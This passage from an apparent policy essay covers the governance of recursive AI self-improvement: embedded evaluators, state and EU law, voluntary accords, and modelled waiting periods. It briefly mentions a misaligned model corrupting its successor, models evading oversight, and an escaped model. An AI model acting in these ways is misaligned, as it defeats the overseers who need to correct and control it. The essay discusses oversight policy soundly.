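Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the team's conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and says it is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to have expertise and to hold no shares in the company they assess.

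RSI is a strong reason to have outside evaluators work inside a company. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor long before release. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

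*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts employees of those companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. In Gyges's view, METR also has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

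Gyges wrote that in September, and METR's unwelcome finding about the pace of Anthropic's research has since weakened the complaint about independence. The complaint about authority is stronger. Evaluators who work by invitation can inform the public while relations with a company are good, but they may lose access when a serious dispute arises, for example if they report that the company is breaking its waiting period. Amodei's third principle would require companies by law to grant access. Legislators would also have to decide who chooses the evaluators and who pays them.

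Inspecting several companies at once is feasible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. However, this was a month-long pilot, all four companies volunteered, and none was Chinese. A permanent system would also need common methods, because otherwise two evaluators could measure the same acceleration at two companies and report different numbers. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes, which cites TechCrunch.

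### What existing law requires

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including a model evading oversight, and developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state. They must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't mention RSI or set any limit on it.

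SB 53 makes a company's own promises partly enforceable, because a developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That penalty is small for a company worth over a trillion dollars. A company can also revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, or it can write a separate framework to comply with the law and commit to less there than in its main safety policy.

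The law's definition of a frontier model leaves a more awkward gap. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later stages such as reinforcement learning. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than that. If Anthropic's figure also includes every stage, some of the most capable models in the world fall outside the definition, and the compute threshold in Becker's bill, 10^25 operations, looks better chosen.

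New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law, but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a state office to oversee them.

European rules address self-improvement more directly. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risks. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code requires every signatory to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and it lists the abilities to self-improve and to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This promise resembles the halt commitment that Anthropic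 dropped, though each company still sets its own standard for acceptable risk.

The Act is binding, and the European Commission can fine companies that break it, but signing the code is optional and Meta declined. The duties also depend on a company putting a model on the European market. A model used only inside an American laboratory to build other models would probably not be covered, although its successor would be if the company sold it in Europe.

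### Agreements without legal force

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it.

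The accord covers training as well as release, and it commits six companies to outside scrutiny that previously only Anthropic had promised. But it sets no speed limit and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. These meetings could be useful, but a president's signature doesn't exempt the companies from competition law if they discuss slowing down.

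In September, around the time of a state visit, the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack. But it wouldn't restrict what either country builds, and recursive self-improvement wouldn't trigger a report unless something went wrong.

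On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement, which he wants to negotiate during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The "Manchester Compact", still only a proposal, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 is a better forum for this than a group of democracies because it includes both the United States and China.

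| Measure | Legally binding? | What it does about RSI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Assessment and reporting of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster incident reports |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is; signing the code is voluntary | Assessment of loss of control, including from automated AI research |
| White House Accord | No | Internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight |
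| US–China hotline | Not on companies | A channel for reporting incidents |
| Manchester Compact | No, a proposal | Oversight, disclosure and independent checks |
| Amodei's principles and California's SB 27 | No, both proposals | Waiting periods and limits on pace |

### Would a speed limit protect the leaders?

Mandatory tests and resident evaluators cost roughly the same however many customers a company has, so they burden small developers most. SB 27 avoids much of this problem by exempting companies that spend less than $1 billion a year on frontier research.

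A waiting period puts the leading developer at a disadvantage, whatever its advocates' motives. It applies to a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, so the leader can't use its best model for its own research, while a company further behind can use everything it has. If the leader may sell the new model during the wait, as SB 27 would allow, a competitor could even buy access and use it for research before the leader can. A sound law would bar every large developer from using the new model for research during the wait, not only the one that trained it.

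### China and the length of the delay

China will not follow American rules, but this is not a decisive objection to them. Amodei would combine domestic limits with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on Chinese access to data centres abroad, stronger security and action against distillation. Mowshowitz supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) adds that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy or steal.

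How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is modest because research continues with the older models. If Amodei is right that American companies lead China by 6 to 12 months, a four-month delay would be shorter than their lead, so the United States could adopt the rule without waiting for a treaty.

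By the same numbers, the rule would fall well short of Amodei's goal of an extra year or two for safety work. Lengthening the wait from 14 days to 60 adds a little under two days of delay for each extra day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months, and would use up the lead over China even at the top of Amodei's range. Beyond that point, a speed limit needs either Chinese cooperation or controls that slow China by about as much.

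Lifland gets similar results. He estimates that the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. His estimates come from the same family of models as Gould and Bostock's, so their agreement is weak confirmation. He also assumes the wait applies to every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's wording.

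Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects the whole approach. He compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that Anthropic's voluntary 14 days amount to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop. The comparison is persuasive if nobody can tell how close the danger is. Amodei's case assumes that evaluators can detect some of the danger, and that the agency in charge of the waiting period would lengthen it when they report danger. His principles allow the agency to do so but don't specify what evidence would require it to.
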